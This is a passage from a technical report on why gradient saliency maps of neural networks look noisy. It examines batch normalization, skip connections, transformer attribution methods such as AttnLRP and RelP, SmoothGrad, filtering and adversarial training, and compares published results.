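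The separate effects also do not simply add up in a large network. A standard ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, which has both batch normalization and skip connections, had an expected frequency of 0.263, well below the 0.390 of the small ReLU network that had neither. The two networks differ in size, data and amount of training, so this comparison cannot isolate a cause, but it does show that a network with batch normalization can have less grainy maps than one without it.

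### Does batch normalization make networks more sensitive?

Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, found on five standard datasets that batch normalization reduced networks' robustness to small adversarial input changes and to noise by double-digit percentages. When they replaced it with weight decay, adversarial vulnerability no longer depended on the number of input values. They connect their results with the exploding gradients that Yang and colleagues had derived for untrained networks.

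Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020), in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, agree that batch normalization makes networks vulnerable, but attribute this to the means and variances stored during training. Adversarial images shift the values entering the normalization layers, so the stored statistics no longer fit. When they used statistics from the current batch of test images, the vulnerability disappeared. Since this is impractical without large batches, they propose a modified form of normalization that performed better against adversarial images.

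Grabska-Barwińska found a similar effect with non-adversarial changes. Among more than 20 ImageNet classifiers, the most robust to changes in the scale of pixel values were VGG-16, VGG-19 and the original Inception network, none of which uses batch normalization. Recomputing the stored statistics made a ResNet-50 more robust, which supports Awais and colleagues' explanation. But some older networks without batch normalization were also fragile, which Grabska-Barwińska suspects is due to a different kind of normalization.

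Using statistics from the current batch also changes the function the network computes. The vulnerability then disappears, but this does not show that the original network, with its stored statistics, had a small or stable input gradient. The two explanations may even describe the same fault, because stored statistics act as part of the weights.

All of this is indirect evidence about grain, because sensitivity depends largely on the gradient's length. Multiplying every entry of the gradient by ten makes a network far more sensitive without changing the texture of its saliency map. The findings of Galloway and colleagues make it more plausible that batch normalization affects the gradients of trained networks, but they cannot confirm the particular effect that Mehrpanah and colleagues found.

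### Do these results contradict the theory of shattered gradients?

At first sight, the results on depth and skip connections conflict with the theory.

| Change to the network | Grain in small trained networks (Mehrpanah and colleagues) | Shattering in untrained networks (Balduzzi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| More layers | Hardly any change | Much more in plain networks |
| Batch normalization | Much more | More in plain networks, less in residual ones |
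| Skip connections | Slightly more | Much less |

But the measurements concern graininess across the pixels of a map, while the theory concerns how the gradient varies across inputs. The checkerboard from the 2×2 filter shows that a network can have grainy maps that are identical for every image, so a part that stabilizes the gradient across inputs need not make any single map smoother. The theory also describes networks with random weights, and its most striking predictions are for networks of 50 or 100 layers.

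In convolutional networks, however, the two properties are not wholly independent. If an untrained network averages its last grid, the correlation between neighbouring derivatives falls with every layer in which neighbouring patches activate different units, so deeper networks of this kind should have grainier maps. The effect could easily be too small to see in a shallow network, so finding none there doesn't rule out an effect in deep ones. For example, if neighbouring patches share 99% of their active units in each layer, the correlation between their derivatives is 0.95 after five layers and 0.61 after 50.

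By the same reasoning, batch normalization should add grain to a plain untrained network, because it magnifies small differences between patches just as it does between images. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that it also adds grain in trained networks, although the cause may be different. Skip connections should reduce the grain, but the measurements show slightly more grain with them. Strided skips could explain this if the networks contained them, or training could have reversed the effect. Mehrpanah and colleagues leave the conflict with Balduzzi's results on skip connections to future research.

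Resolving this would require measuring both properties in the same networks, with and without each part, at depths from about five to 50 layers, before and after training. None of these studies did so. Muzellec and colleagues came closest by comparing trained and untrained networks, but they measured only graininess across pixels and did not vary normalization or skip connections.

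## Do transformers have shattered gradients?

Balduzzi and colleagues developed their theory of shattered gradients for untrained ReLU networks. Language models are trained transformers, which differ from those networks in almost every part, but papers that trace a language model's output back to the words in its prompt often attribute the unreliability of raw gradients to shattering. Skip connections should make a transformer's gradients much steadier across inputs than those of an equally deep plain network, though attention may undo some of this after training. The papers that cite the theory mostly show that gradients are a poor guide to which words matter, which can happen without shattering.

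### Cited more often than measured

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) cites Balduzzi's theory to explain why gradients give noisy explanations in models with many layers. Transformers take in tokens, such as words, pieces of words or patches of an image. The paper's main test is to replace tokens in order of the importance an explanation gives them and record how the model's output changes. This shows whether the explanation finds the tokens that matter, but not whether the gradient changes between similar inputs.

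*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) cites the theory for the same purpose, then tests how well gradients predict the effect of replacing activations inside a model. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) mentions "saturation and shattering" in a single sentence, then tests which tokens a model needs. None of these experiments compares gradients at neighbouring inputs.

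The term "shattered gradients" has also changed meaning. Balduzzi's definition concerns gradients at different inputs, but *GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025), which explains models that handle both images and text, uses the term for gradients that fluctuate from layer to layer.

Myana and colleagues came closest to measuring gradient shattering in transformers directly. In their test, explanations of two vision transformers changed by a much larger proportion than the images did. But those explanations combined many gradients, so the test doesn't show how much a single raw gradient varies.

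### How a transformer differs from the theory's networks

A transformer keeps a vector for each token and updates it layer by layer. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feedforward block, which processes each token separately. In the modern design that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe, a layer computes

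u = x + Attention(norm(x)),

y = u + Feedforward(norm(u)).

The predictions below extend the path-counting argument to this design and are not published results.

Skip connections should greatly reduce how much a transformer's gradients vary across inputs. Every block has a skip connection, and normalization applies to the block's input but not to the skip. With this arrangement, gradient correlation falls only as 1/√L. A model with 32 layers has 64 blocks. If each block halved the covariance, as a ReLU layer does for typical inputs, the correlation would be about 0.14, compared with 5 × 10⁻²⁰ in a plain network of 64 layers.

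Layer normalization should raise the gradient's variation only slightly. It subtracts the mean of a single token's vector and divides by its standard deviation σ. Unlike batch normalization, it uses no statistics from other examples, so it cannot remove what the examples have in common. It still makes the gradient depend on the input, because the backward pass divides the gradient by σ, which differs between tokens, and removes the gradient's component along the normalized vector. That component is usually small, since it is only one direction among thousands.

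Smooth activations should reduce gradient variation, but mainly between inputs that are very similar. Suppose a layer has random weights and its units receive values of variance 1. For two inputs at right angles, the earlier angle calculation with GELU's slope gives a correlation factor of 0.55 per layer, only slightly better than ReLU's 0.5. For inputs 0.01 radians apart, a ReLU layer loses about 0.3% of the correlation, while a GELU layer loses only about 0.003%.

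Many current language models use gated units, which multiply two signals, g and u. The derivative of gu with respect to u is g, and the derivative with respect to g is u. The gradient therefore changes whenever either signal does, even if no unit switches on or off, so gating should make the gradient vary more across inputs.

Attention should raise it too, especially after training. The attention output for token i is a weighted average,

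oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ,

where vⱼ is a vector computed from token j. The weights aᵢⱼ come from a softmax over scores sᵢⱼ, which measure how well the two tokens match. With fixed weights, attention would be linear and would have the same gradient for every input. But the weights depend on the input, which also adds a second route for the gradient, through the scores:

∂oᵢ/∂sᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ (vⱼ − oᵢ).

Suppose two tokens have scores of 2 and −2, which give them weights of 0.98 and 0.02. If a change in the prompt swaps the scores, most of the gradient through the vectors vⱼ moves from one token to the other, much as in max pooling. Before training, the scores are usually small and the weights nearly equal, so attention is close to plain averaging.

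The last difference is that text can't be changed by a tiny amount. A language model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and researchers take the gradient with respect to that vector. Moving the embedding slightly produces an input that matches no text, and changing a word moves it far. Gradients should therefore differ more between prompts that differ by one word than between an image and a slightly noisy copy, even if the language model's gradients change no faster with distance than the image model's.

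### Grain in vision transformers

Achtibat and colleagues saw pronounced noise in explanations of vision transformers, but reported that "LLMs lack visible noise". Part of this difference may come from how researchers display explanations. An image map can show a value for every pixel, but an explanation of text usually reduces thousands of derivatives to one number per token, such as the length of the gradient. If a token's gradient were 4,096 independent Gaussian values, its length would vary by only about 1%, even though its direction would be completely random.

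Mehrpanah and colleagues measured how grainy vision transformers' saliency maps are using expected frequency, the average spatial frequency in a map. On ImageNet, it was 0.222 × 10⁻⁴ for ViT-B16, a transformer that divides each image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and 0.263 × 10⁻⁴ for ResNet-50, a convolutional network. The transformer's maps were therefore somewhat less grainy.

ViT-B16 uses GELU and ResNet-50 uses ReLU, so the activation function might explain the difference. To check, Mehrpanah and his co-authors trained ViT-B16 from scratch on Imagenette with each activation. Expected frequency was 0.239 with ReLU and 0.248 with GELU, the reverse of what their theory predicts. They conclude that the transformer architecture matters more than the activation, and suggest that transformers do not fit the kernel their theory assumes. They report no spread across training runs, so the 4%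 difference could be due to chance. It is also much smaller than the effect in their small convolutional networks, where a smoother activation nearly halved expected frequency.

The patches may matter more. ViT-B16 turns each patch into a vector with a single linear layer, so the saliency map within a patch is a weighted sum of that layer's learned filters. If the filters are smooth, the map will be fairly smooth within each patch, whatever happens in later layers.

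These figures measure graininess across pixels and are weak evidence about how the gradient varies across inputs. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, lowered expected frequency from 0.263 to 0.247 in ResNet-50, but only from 0.222 to 0.221 in ViT-B16. The small change in ViT-B16 is compatible with a gradient that is either very stable or very unstable between noisy copies, because expected frequency ignores the overall strength of a map, and averaging many unrelated white-noise maps produces fainter white noise with the same spectrum.

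### How well raw gradients find important words

Jantsch and colleagues tested attribution methods on the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They replaced the embeddings of the tokens ranked highest by each method with zeros and recorded the probability of the correct next token. They then repeated the measurement, keeping those tokens and zeroing the rest. The score is the second result minus the first, combined over different numbers of tokens, so higher is better.

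| Method | Factual sentences | Question answering | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Gradient × input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

Ranking inputs by their raw gradients did about as well as ranking them at random. A perfectly stable gradient could do just as badly, so this result doesn't establish that the gradients are noisy. In a linear model, for example, the gradient never changes, but each input's contribution also depends on its value. Multiplying the gradient by the input corrects for this, and it improved the score considerably on question answering.

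Transformers' input gradients are not pure noise. Achtibat and colleagues asked models to answer questions about a passage, then checked whether the token with the highest attribution was part of the correct answer. With gradient × input, the top token was in the answer 56% of the time for Mixtral 8x7b and 60% for Flan-T5-XL, compared with 3% for random attributions.

### Changing the rules of the backward pass

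Instead of averaging gradients, one can change how the signal passes back through the parts of a transformer that cause trouble. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and divides it among the units in the layer below, then repeats this down to the input. Under its basic ε-rule, the share of input i is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ Wⱼᵢ xᵢ Rⱼ / (zⱼ + ε),

where Rⱼ is the share already given to unit j, zⱼ is that unit's weighted sum, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero.

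*XAI for Transformers* (2022) identifies attention heads and layer normalization as the main reasons that gradient explanations of transformers are unreliable. These explanations can be unreliable even without noise, as RMSNorm, a simpler form of layer normalization used in Llama 2, shows. It divides a vector by its root mean square, which for (3, 4) is about 3.54, so the first output is 3/3.54 ≈ 0.85. The gradient of this output is about (0.18, −0.14). Multiplying each component by its input gives contributions of 0.54 and −0.54, which sum to zero even though the output is 0.85.

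The contributions always cancel, because scaling the whole vector leaves the output unchanged. Treating the divisor 3.54 as a constant instead gives contributions of 0.85 and 0, which add up to the output. Raw gradients are therefore a misleading way to explain normalization, however steady they are.

Conservative propagation, the method in *XAI for Transformers*, treats these divisors and the attention weights as constants. *Playing the network backward* (2026) explains that this method sends relevance only through the vectors that attention averages. AttnLRP also sends relevance through the softmax and the attention scores, so it can credit a token for directing attention elsewhere. Achtibat and colleagues compared the methods by replacing tokens from least to most relevant and in the opposite order. They scored each method by the area between the two resulting curves.

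| Method | ViT-B-16, ImageNet | LLaMA 2-7b, film reviews | LLaMA 2-7b, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Gradient × input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.04 | 0.25 | −2.22 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Conservative propagation, ε-rule | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| Conservative propagation, γ-rule | 6.06 | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

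For the vision transformer, most of the improvement came from replacing the ε-rule with the γ-rule in the linear layers. The γ-rule gives positive contributions extra weight. Suppose a unit has a relevance of 1 to pass on, and its contributions are 10 and −9, which add up to 1. The ε-rule passes on 10 and −9. If the γ-rule doubles the positive contribution, the total becomes 11, and the shares are 20/11 ≈ 1.8 and −9/11 ≈ −0.8. This dampens the large opposing values that arise when contributions nearly cancel. The size of the improvement suggests that vision transformers have a real noise problem, but the γ-rule would help with near-cancellation whether or not the gradient varied across inputs.

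For language models, Achtibat and colleagues used the ε-rule throughout, so AttnLRP's advantage there does not depend on this kind of noise reduction. Later methods build on AttnLRP's approach. Jantsch and colleagues use its treatment of the softmax to pass the vector for the target word back through an otherwise frozen model. *Revisiting LRP* points out that earlier rules overlook positional encoding, which represents the order of the tokens, and so lose some of the relevance.

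Rezaei Jafari and colleagues apply such rules to components inside language models. In activation patching, researchers replace a component's activation with its value from another prompt and measure the effect on the output. Attribution patching estimates this effect with less computation by multiplying the change in activation by the gradient. Their method, RelP, replaces the gradient with a coefficient from LRP.

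Rezaei Jafari and her co-authors used 100 pairs of prompts about one person giving something to another, swapping the two names' roles within each pair. For the outputs of the feedforward blocks in GPT-2 Large, the gradient estimate had a correlation of 0.006 with the true effects, compared with 0.956 for RelP. RelP also did better across the other seven models, though its advantage was smaller for attention outputs.

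An exact gradient can fail to predict the effect of a large change, so a correlation of 0.006 does not prove that the gradient is shattered. For example, moving the input of a GELU unit from −1 to 1 raises its output by 1.0. The slope at −1 is about −0.08, so the gradient predicts a fall of 0.17. RelP treats GELU as its input multiplied by a fixed factor, here 0.16, and predicts a rise of 0.32, which is too small but in the right direction. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes such failures to large activations and the nonlinearity of layer normalization. They changed the rules for several parts at once, so their result does not show how much each part contributes.

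### Saturation and redundancy

A gradient is saturated when it is close to zero even though a larger change to the input would alter the output. This often happens in the softmax in attention. With two tokens, the derivative of a weight a with respect to its own score is a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when the weights are equal but about 0.02 when one of them is 0.98. A large enough change to the scores would still shift almost all the attention to the other token.

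Averaging gradients over nearby inputs, as SmoothGrad does, should help against shattering but not much against saturation, because nearby inputs are saturated too. Integrated Gradients can help with saturation because its path starts from a distant baseline. In tests by Achtibat and colleagues on LLaMA 2, Integrated Gradients clearly beat gradient × input, while SmoothGrad helped slightly on film reviews and did worse than random on Wikipedia. This suggests that saturation is the bigger problem in language models, but the evidence is not decisive, because the other two methods multiply gradients by the input and their version of SmoothGrad does not.

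Integrated Gradients does not always work either. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) joined story excerpts to science passages and asked questions that only the science passages answered. On four language models, Integrated Gradients scored between −0.28 and −0.41, meaning it gave more weight to the irrelevant story. The sizes of these scores are hard to interpret because several methods score above 2, although the paper's definition allows no score above 1.

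Redundancy also makes gradients misleading. If two components do the same job, removing either one changes little, even if both have large gradients. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained four-layer transformers to reverse or sort lists of numbers, then compared the size of the gradient for each of 20 components (with respect to weights, not inputs) with the accuracy lost by removing that component. The average rank correlation was 0.72 for reversing but only 0.27 for sorting, where it ranged from −0.18 to 0.64 across ten seeds.

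In the sorting networks, removing one of the components that gradients overrated lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8. The individual losses from even two components would add up to about 6 points, so the combined loss is at most about seven times what the individual results predict, not 14 times as Ye describes it. This is still strong evidence that the components are redundant. Smoothing the gradient would not reveal that redundancy, because the components' importance shows only when they are removed together.

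## Is the noise an artefact, and what is lost by removing it?

An input gradient is correct by definition, but only for vanishingly small changes to the pixels. People usually read a saliency map as a picture of what the network relied on, which depends on larger changes. Fine detail in the gradient can be accurate for tiny changes but irrelevant to larger ones. Removing this detail can make the network's broad behaviour clearer, but it discards information about the network's exact local response.

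### Competing explanations

Smilkov and colleagues conjectured that the noise comes from meaningless local fluctuations. They also considered that a saliency map might faithfully describe a network that bases its decisions on pixels scattered across the image. They said one could not tell in advance which was true.

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, objected that researchers had designed many methods around such untested explanations. They proposed that the noise arises because networks do not filter out irrelevant features. A ReLU unit passes on any positive value, whether it helps identify the object or not, so the background of an image also receives a gradient.

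More than one of these explanations can be true at once. If a network passes on background features, its score may respond slightly to background pixels, and a map that shows this response represents the network faithfully. The response may also fluctuate from one input to the next.

Kim and his co-authors replaced the upper left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with a 10×10-pixel patch of random values. The patch contained no information about the class, and a convolutional network trained on these images was about as accurate as one trained on the originals. Yet its saliency maps consistently had nonzero values inside the patch across the test images. They concluded that saliency maps can be misleading, but did not conclude that all noise comes from irrelevant features.

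The experiment shows that a map can highlight pixels that are useless for the task, but not that the map is wrong about the network. A convolutional layer applies the same filters everywhere, so filters that detect useful edges elsewhere also respond to the patch. Unless later layers learn to ignore that corner, changing the patch changes the score, and the gradient is correctly nonzero. When Kim and colleagues later used the patch to compare explanation methods, it was identical in every image, so the network could not learn to ignore changes in it.

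Kim and colleagues also tested more directly what the network relies on. In 100 correctly classified images, they switched off hidden activations in random order, either on the object or in the background. Switching off object activations reduced the network's lead for the correct class more than switching off background ones. Yet when they inspected the activations by eye, the filters seemed to pass on object and background activations about equally often. This supports the view that irrelevant features leak through, although they left a count to future work.

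### Rectified Gradient and its bias

Kim and colleagues designed Rectified Gradient to block these features on the way back through the network. Ordinarily, a ReLU unit passes the gradient back whenever it is on. Under their rule, it does so only if

a · R > τ,

where a is the unit's activation, R is the gradient arriving from above and τ is a threshold. The product a · R estimates how much the unit contributes to the score. They usually set τ at the 98th percentile in each layer, so only the top 2% of units pass anything back.

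For example, if the activations in the function a₁ + 10a₂ − 100a₃ + 1000a₄ are 3, 2, 1 and 0, their contributions are 3, 20, −100 and 0, so a strict threshold keeps only a₂. Selecting by activation alone would keep a₁, and selecting by gradient alone would keep a₄, which contributes nothing. Finally, Rectified Gradient multiplies the result at each pixel by the pixel's value and discards anything negative.

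To evaluate the maps, Kim and colleagues removed the pixels that each method ranked highest, retrained the classifier on the altered images and measured its accuracy. They repeated this with the lowest-ranked pixels. The scores summarize accuracy over different numbers of removed pixels, and lower is better in both columns.

| Method | Highest-ranked pixels removed | Lowest-ranked pixels removed |
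|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.5562 | 0.4438 |
| Gradient | 0.5568 | 0.4455 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.5536 | 0.4444 |
| Gradient × input | 0.5408 | 0.4176 |
| Rectified Gradient | 0.5385 | 0.3382 |

The raw gradient did no better than a random order. Multiplying it by the input closes nearly 90% of the gap to Rectified Gradient in the first column and about a quarter in the second. Much of Rectified Gradient's success in the first test may therefore come from its final multiplication by the input rather than from blocking irrelevant features.

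That multiplication is also the method's main flaw. It gives every pixel with a value of 0 an importance of 0, and it favours bright pixels if 0 stands for black. Brocki and Chung (2020), in *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps*, showed this by adding black squares to 2,000 of 4,000 photographs and training a network to detect them. Only the square distinguished the two classes, and the network was 99.8% accurate, but Rectified Gradient gave every pixel in the square a score of zero. When they removed the multiplication, the square stood out.

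Rescaling the pixels only moves the bias. If values run from −0.5 to 0.5, the zero point is mid-grey, and the method suppresses grey objects such as great grey owls. Smilkov and colleagues had already warned that multiplying by the input could hide a black ball on a white background. In its favour, they noted that in a linear model w·x, the product wᵢxᵢ is exactly what pixel i contributes to the score. But that contribution is relative to an all-zero image, and which colour counts as zero is a convention.

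Brocki and Chung also wanted cleaner maps, so they kept the threshold, but they conceded that a noisy map might accurately reflect the model's behaviour.

### Does the gradient need its fine detail?

Muzellec and colleagues tested whether the high spatial frequencies in a gradient carry information about how the network responds. A small change ε to an image x should alter the output by about ε · ∇f(x). They removed all spatial frequencies above a cutoff from the gradient and measured how much less accurate this estimate became. Even with only the lowest frequencies left, the error stayed close to that of the full gradient. Replacing the gradient with zeros, random noise or a shuffled version of itself gave much larger errors. They concluded that the high frequencies are uninformative and can be treated as noise.

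How much this shows depends on the changes they tested. Suppose the gradient over a row of four pixels is (4, −2, 4, −2), the sum of a smooth part (1, 1, 1, 1) and a fine part (3, −3, 3, −3). Brightening every pixel by 0.1 raises the score by 0.4, and the smooth part alone predicts this exactly. Alternately brightening and darkening the pixels by 0.1 raises the score by 1.2, but the smooth part predicts no change. A smooth change can't show whether the network relies on fine detail, because the fine part of the gradient cancels out.

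Muzellec and her co-authors say that they used different values of ε, but they don't describe their spatial pattern. Independent noise at every pixel would have spread its energy evenly over all frequencies. The strongest filter kept well under 1% of the frequencies, so the filtered gradient could have predicted the effect of such noise only if nearly all the gradient's energy lay in those frequencies. This is hard to reconcile with the strong high frequencies they found in gradients, so the changes they tested were probably fairly smooth.

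If so, the test supports a narrower conclusion that fine detail in the gradient has little effect on the response to smooth changes. This is still useful, because photographs differ mostly in their coarse structure. We can infer little from it about adversarial changes, which can exploit this fine detail directly. A more decisive test would apply smooth and fine-grained changes of equal size and compare the errors.

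### Filtered maps and faithfulness scores

Muzellec and colleagues turned the filter into a method called FORGrad. For each combination of network and explanation method, they chose the cutoff that gave the highest faithfulness score on 1,280 images, then tested it on another 1,280. The score is one measurement minus another. The first tracks how the class probability rises as pixels are added to a blank image in order of importance. The second tracks the probability as pixels are removed from the original image in the same order. The table gives scores for ResNet50, where higher is better.

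| Method | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Gradient × input | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 | 0.35 |

Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients at every ReLU, and VarGrad uses the variance of the gradient over noisy copies of the image. Filtered SmoothGrad scored close to RISE, a method that masks random parts of the image and records the effect on the output. RISE scored 0.41 but took 626 seconds for 100 images, compared with 48 seconds for filtered SmoothGrad.

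The cutoff was chosen to maximize the score, so some improvement was likely, but the gains held up on new images. The score also doesn't simply reward smooth maps. In this check, randomly placed smooth blobs scored −0.018, compared with 0.041 for random grainy maps and 0.189 for the unfiltered gradient. But filtering pools the values of neighbouring pixels, which helps a map locate an object even if the discarded detail was real. The higher scores therefore show that filtered maps rank pixels for removal better, but not that the original gradient was wrong.

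A second fidelity measure correlates the importance of random sets of pixels with the drop in score when those pixels are removed. For the gradient, it fell only from 0.40 to 0.39. Muzellec and colleagues discount this result because random grainy maps reached 0.31 on this measure and random smooth maps only 0.14.

Filtering helped vision transformers less. *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (2025) also objects that FORGrad uses the same cutoff for every image and can only suppress high frequencies. If the network recognizes one animal by its outline and another by its fur, a cutoff that suits the outline may remove the evidence that the network used the fur.

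### Averaging describes a smoother function

SmoothGrad removes a different kind of detail. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) analyses it by treating the network's output as a sum of waves. Frequency here means how quickly the output changes with a pixel's value, not how quickly a map varies across the image.

Differentiating a wave multiplies its size by its frequency ω, so the gradient exaggerates rapid fluctuations. Averaging over Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ multiplies the wave by exp(−ω²σ²/2), which suppresses them. Together, the two steps multiply it by

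ω · exp(−ω²σ²/2).

This factor is largest at ω = 1/σ. SmoothGrad therefore emphasizes a band of frequencies that depends on the noise level the user chooses. Ten times as much noise shifts the band to frequencies ten times lower.

A function of two pixels shows what this means in practice:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.01 · sin(1000x₂).

At x₂ = 0 the gradient is (1, 10), so the second pixel appears ten times as important as the first. Averaging the gradient over noise with σ = 0.01 shrinks the second entry by a factor of e⁵⁰, which leaves practically (1, 0). Both maps are right, but for changes of different sizes. Raising x₂ from 0 to 0.001 increases the output by about 0.008, eight times as much as the same change in x₁. Raising x₁ by 0.1 increases the output by 0.1, while changing x₂ from 0 by any amount moves the output by at most 0.01.

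The noise level thus determines how large a change the map describes. The same paper proves that changing the noise level can reverse which pixels rank as more important in a version of SmoothGrad that averages squared gradients. It proposes choosing the level by a fixed rule or combining several levels.

There is also an exact way to state what SmoothGrad computes. Let

f̃(x) = E[f(x + ε)]

be the network's average score over noisy copies of x. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so with enough copies SmoothGrad gives the exact gradient of f̃. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out, any guarantees that come with the map then apply to the smoothed model.

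In the three-unit network from the start of this report, the output decreases from x = 0.5 to x = 0.6, where the gradient is −1. Averaging the gradient around x = 0.55 with σ = 0.1 gives a slope of about +0.54. That slope is correct for the smoothed function and for the overall trend, but it has the wrong sign for anyone trying to find out why the output decreases there.

To defend against manipulated explanations, Dombrowski and her co-authors proposed replacing ReLU with softplus when computing the map. The resulting map is the exact gradient of the softplus network, so it describes the original classifier only as well as the two networks respond similarly to input changes of the size that matters to the user.

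### Measuring the difference

In their work on expected frequency, Mehrpanah and colleagues define an "explanation gap" between a network f and the smoother function f̃ that a method implicitly explains:

G = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx.

For the raw gradient, f̃ is f itself and the gap is zero. For most other methods f̃ is not known explicitly, so the absolute difference between the expected frequency of the method's maps and that of the raw gradient is used as a substitute for the gap. The table gives this difference multiplied by 10⁴. The two small convolutional networks were trained on Imagenette and the other two on ImageNet.

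| Method | Small ReLU network | Small softplus network | ResNet-50 | ViT-B16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.104 | 0.005 | 0.017 | 0.001 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.090 | 0.000 | 0.031 | 0.000 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| LRP | 0.005 | – | 0.019 | – |
| Grad-CAM | 0.097 | 0.025 | 0.130 | 0.041 |

DeepLIFT compares a network's activations with those for a reference image. SmoothGrad changed the ReLU network's saliency maps about twenty times as much as the softplus network's, because the softplus network's gradients were already smooth. Guided backpropagation gives the same result as the ordinary gradient in the softplus network and the transformer, probably because neither contains a ReLU for it to modify.

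These figures measure a change in texture and are a poor measure of faithfulness. A mirror image of a saliency map has the same expected frequency as the original, so the gap between them would be zero even if the mirror image highlighted the wrong side of the picture. A large gap shows that a method has altered the gradient, but a method can also alter the gradient and leave only a small gap.

Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, compare the maps directly and relate what averaging loses to what it gains. Their fidelity error is the expected distance between the averaged map and the raw one, in the worst case over images and training sets. They prove that it is at most

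Λ σ √m,

where m is the number of input values and Λ depends on the sizes of the weights. Their stability error measures how much a map changes when one training example changes. The upper limit they prove for SmoothGrad's stability error falls in proportion to

σ^(−1/(1 + βc)),

where β describes how sharply the training loss curves and c sets the size of the training steps. If βc = 1, quadrupling the noise halves this limit and quadruples the limit on the fidelity error.

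Both results are upper limits, so they do not prove that a real network must trade one property for the other. The fidelity limit also holds only for smooth activation functions. In a ReLU network, the averaged gradient at an input exactly on a region border can differ from the raw gradient by half the jump in gradient across that border, however little noise is added. The stability error also depends on the length of the gradient, so a method that halved every entry would appear twice as stable. Still, in experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, stability error fell and fidelity error rose steadily as σ increased, as the theorems suggest.

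Ye and Farnia therefore recommend choosing σ to suit the purpose. They consider fidelity more important for finding out why a network misclassified an image, and stability more important for using networks to make discoveries about the world.

### Changing the network instead

One can also use adversarial training to get a network whose exact gradient is cleaner, so there is no need to remove noise afterwards. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that the saliency maps of such networks were much sparser than those of ordinary ones and concentrated on the outlines of objects. They mainly compared SmoothGrad maps but reported that raw gradients led to the same conclusion.

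They then checked whether the networks really used different features. They repainted test images in the style of other pictures, which destroys most textures but preserves overall shapes. Among the images a network had originally classified correctly, they counted how many it still got right. The table gives results for ResNet-18 on Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 257 categories.

| Training | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy after repainting |
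|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.3% | 16.8% |
| Ordinary, deliberately undertrained | 69.0% | 9.8% |
| Adversarial, weak attacks | 79.1% | 22.1% |
| Adversarial, strong attacks | 66.4% | 19.8% |

The undertrained network is an important control because it shows that lower accuracy alone does not make a network rely less on texture. The results support the view that a noisy map can be partly accurate, since ordinary networks use fine texture more than adversarially trained ones do, and their gradients reflect this. But the experiment doesn't show that every speck in an ordinary network's map marks a texture the network relies on.

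Adversarial training lowers accuracy, by about 4 percentage points with weak attacks and up to 17 with strong ones. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) found that it made saliency maps sparser and steadier under random noise, but "sometimes brittle". Blurring the activations in intermediate layers during adversarial training made the maps more coherent.

Training a network to have cleaner gradients can change how it behaves, which suggests that the noise is more than a display problem. In *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019) trained networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 to match saliency maps from adversarially trained networks while keeping their own gradients small. These networks resisted attacks better than networks trained only to have small gradients, so the pattern of the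 gradient matters as well as its size. Using SmoothGrad maps as targets helped further. But the target maps came from robust networks, so training on them may have provided useful information about the classes as well as encouraging clean gradients.

Smoother activation functions are another way to reduce the noise, but when accuracy was not capped, the smoothest of the softplus networks that Mehrpanah and his co-authors trained were the least accurate. They attribute this to the networks' reduced ability to learn fine detail. Slower or less successful training could also explain it, since they note that initialization methods are better established for ReLU networks.

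However, at least some of the grain is unnecessary. Smoother activations also reduced it when training stopped at the same accuracy, and Herdt and his co-authors reduced it, with almost no loss of accuracy, by replacing downsampling layers. These results are compatible with some of the fine detail helping classification and some being a by-product of the network's design.

Smilkov and colleagues reported that adding noise to the training images also made saliency maps cleaner, and that this worked best when combined with SmoothGrad. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that such noise had almost no effect on the spectrum. The two results need not conflict, because Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye and used different networks.

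### Softening only the backward pass

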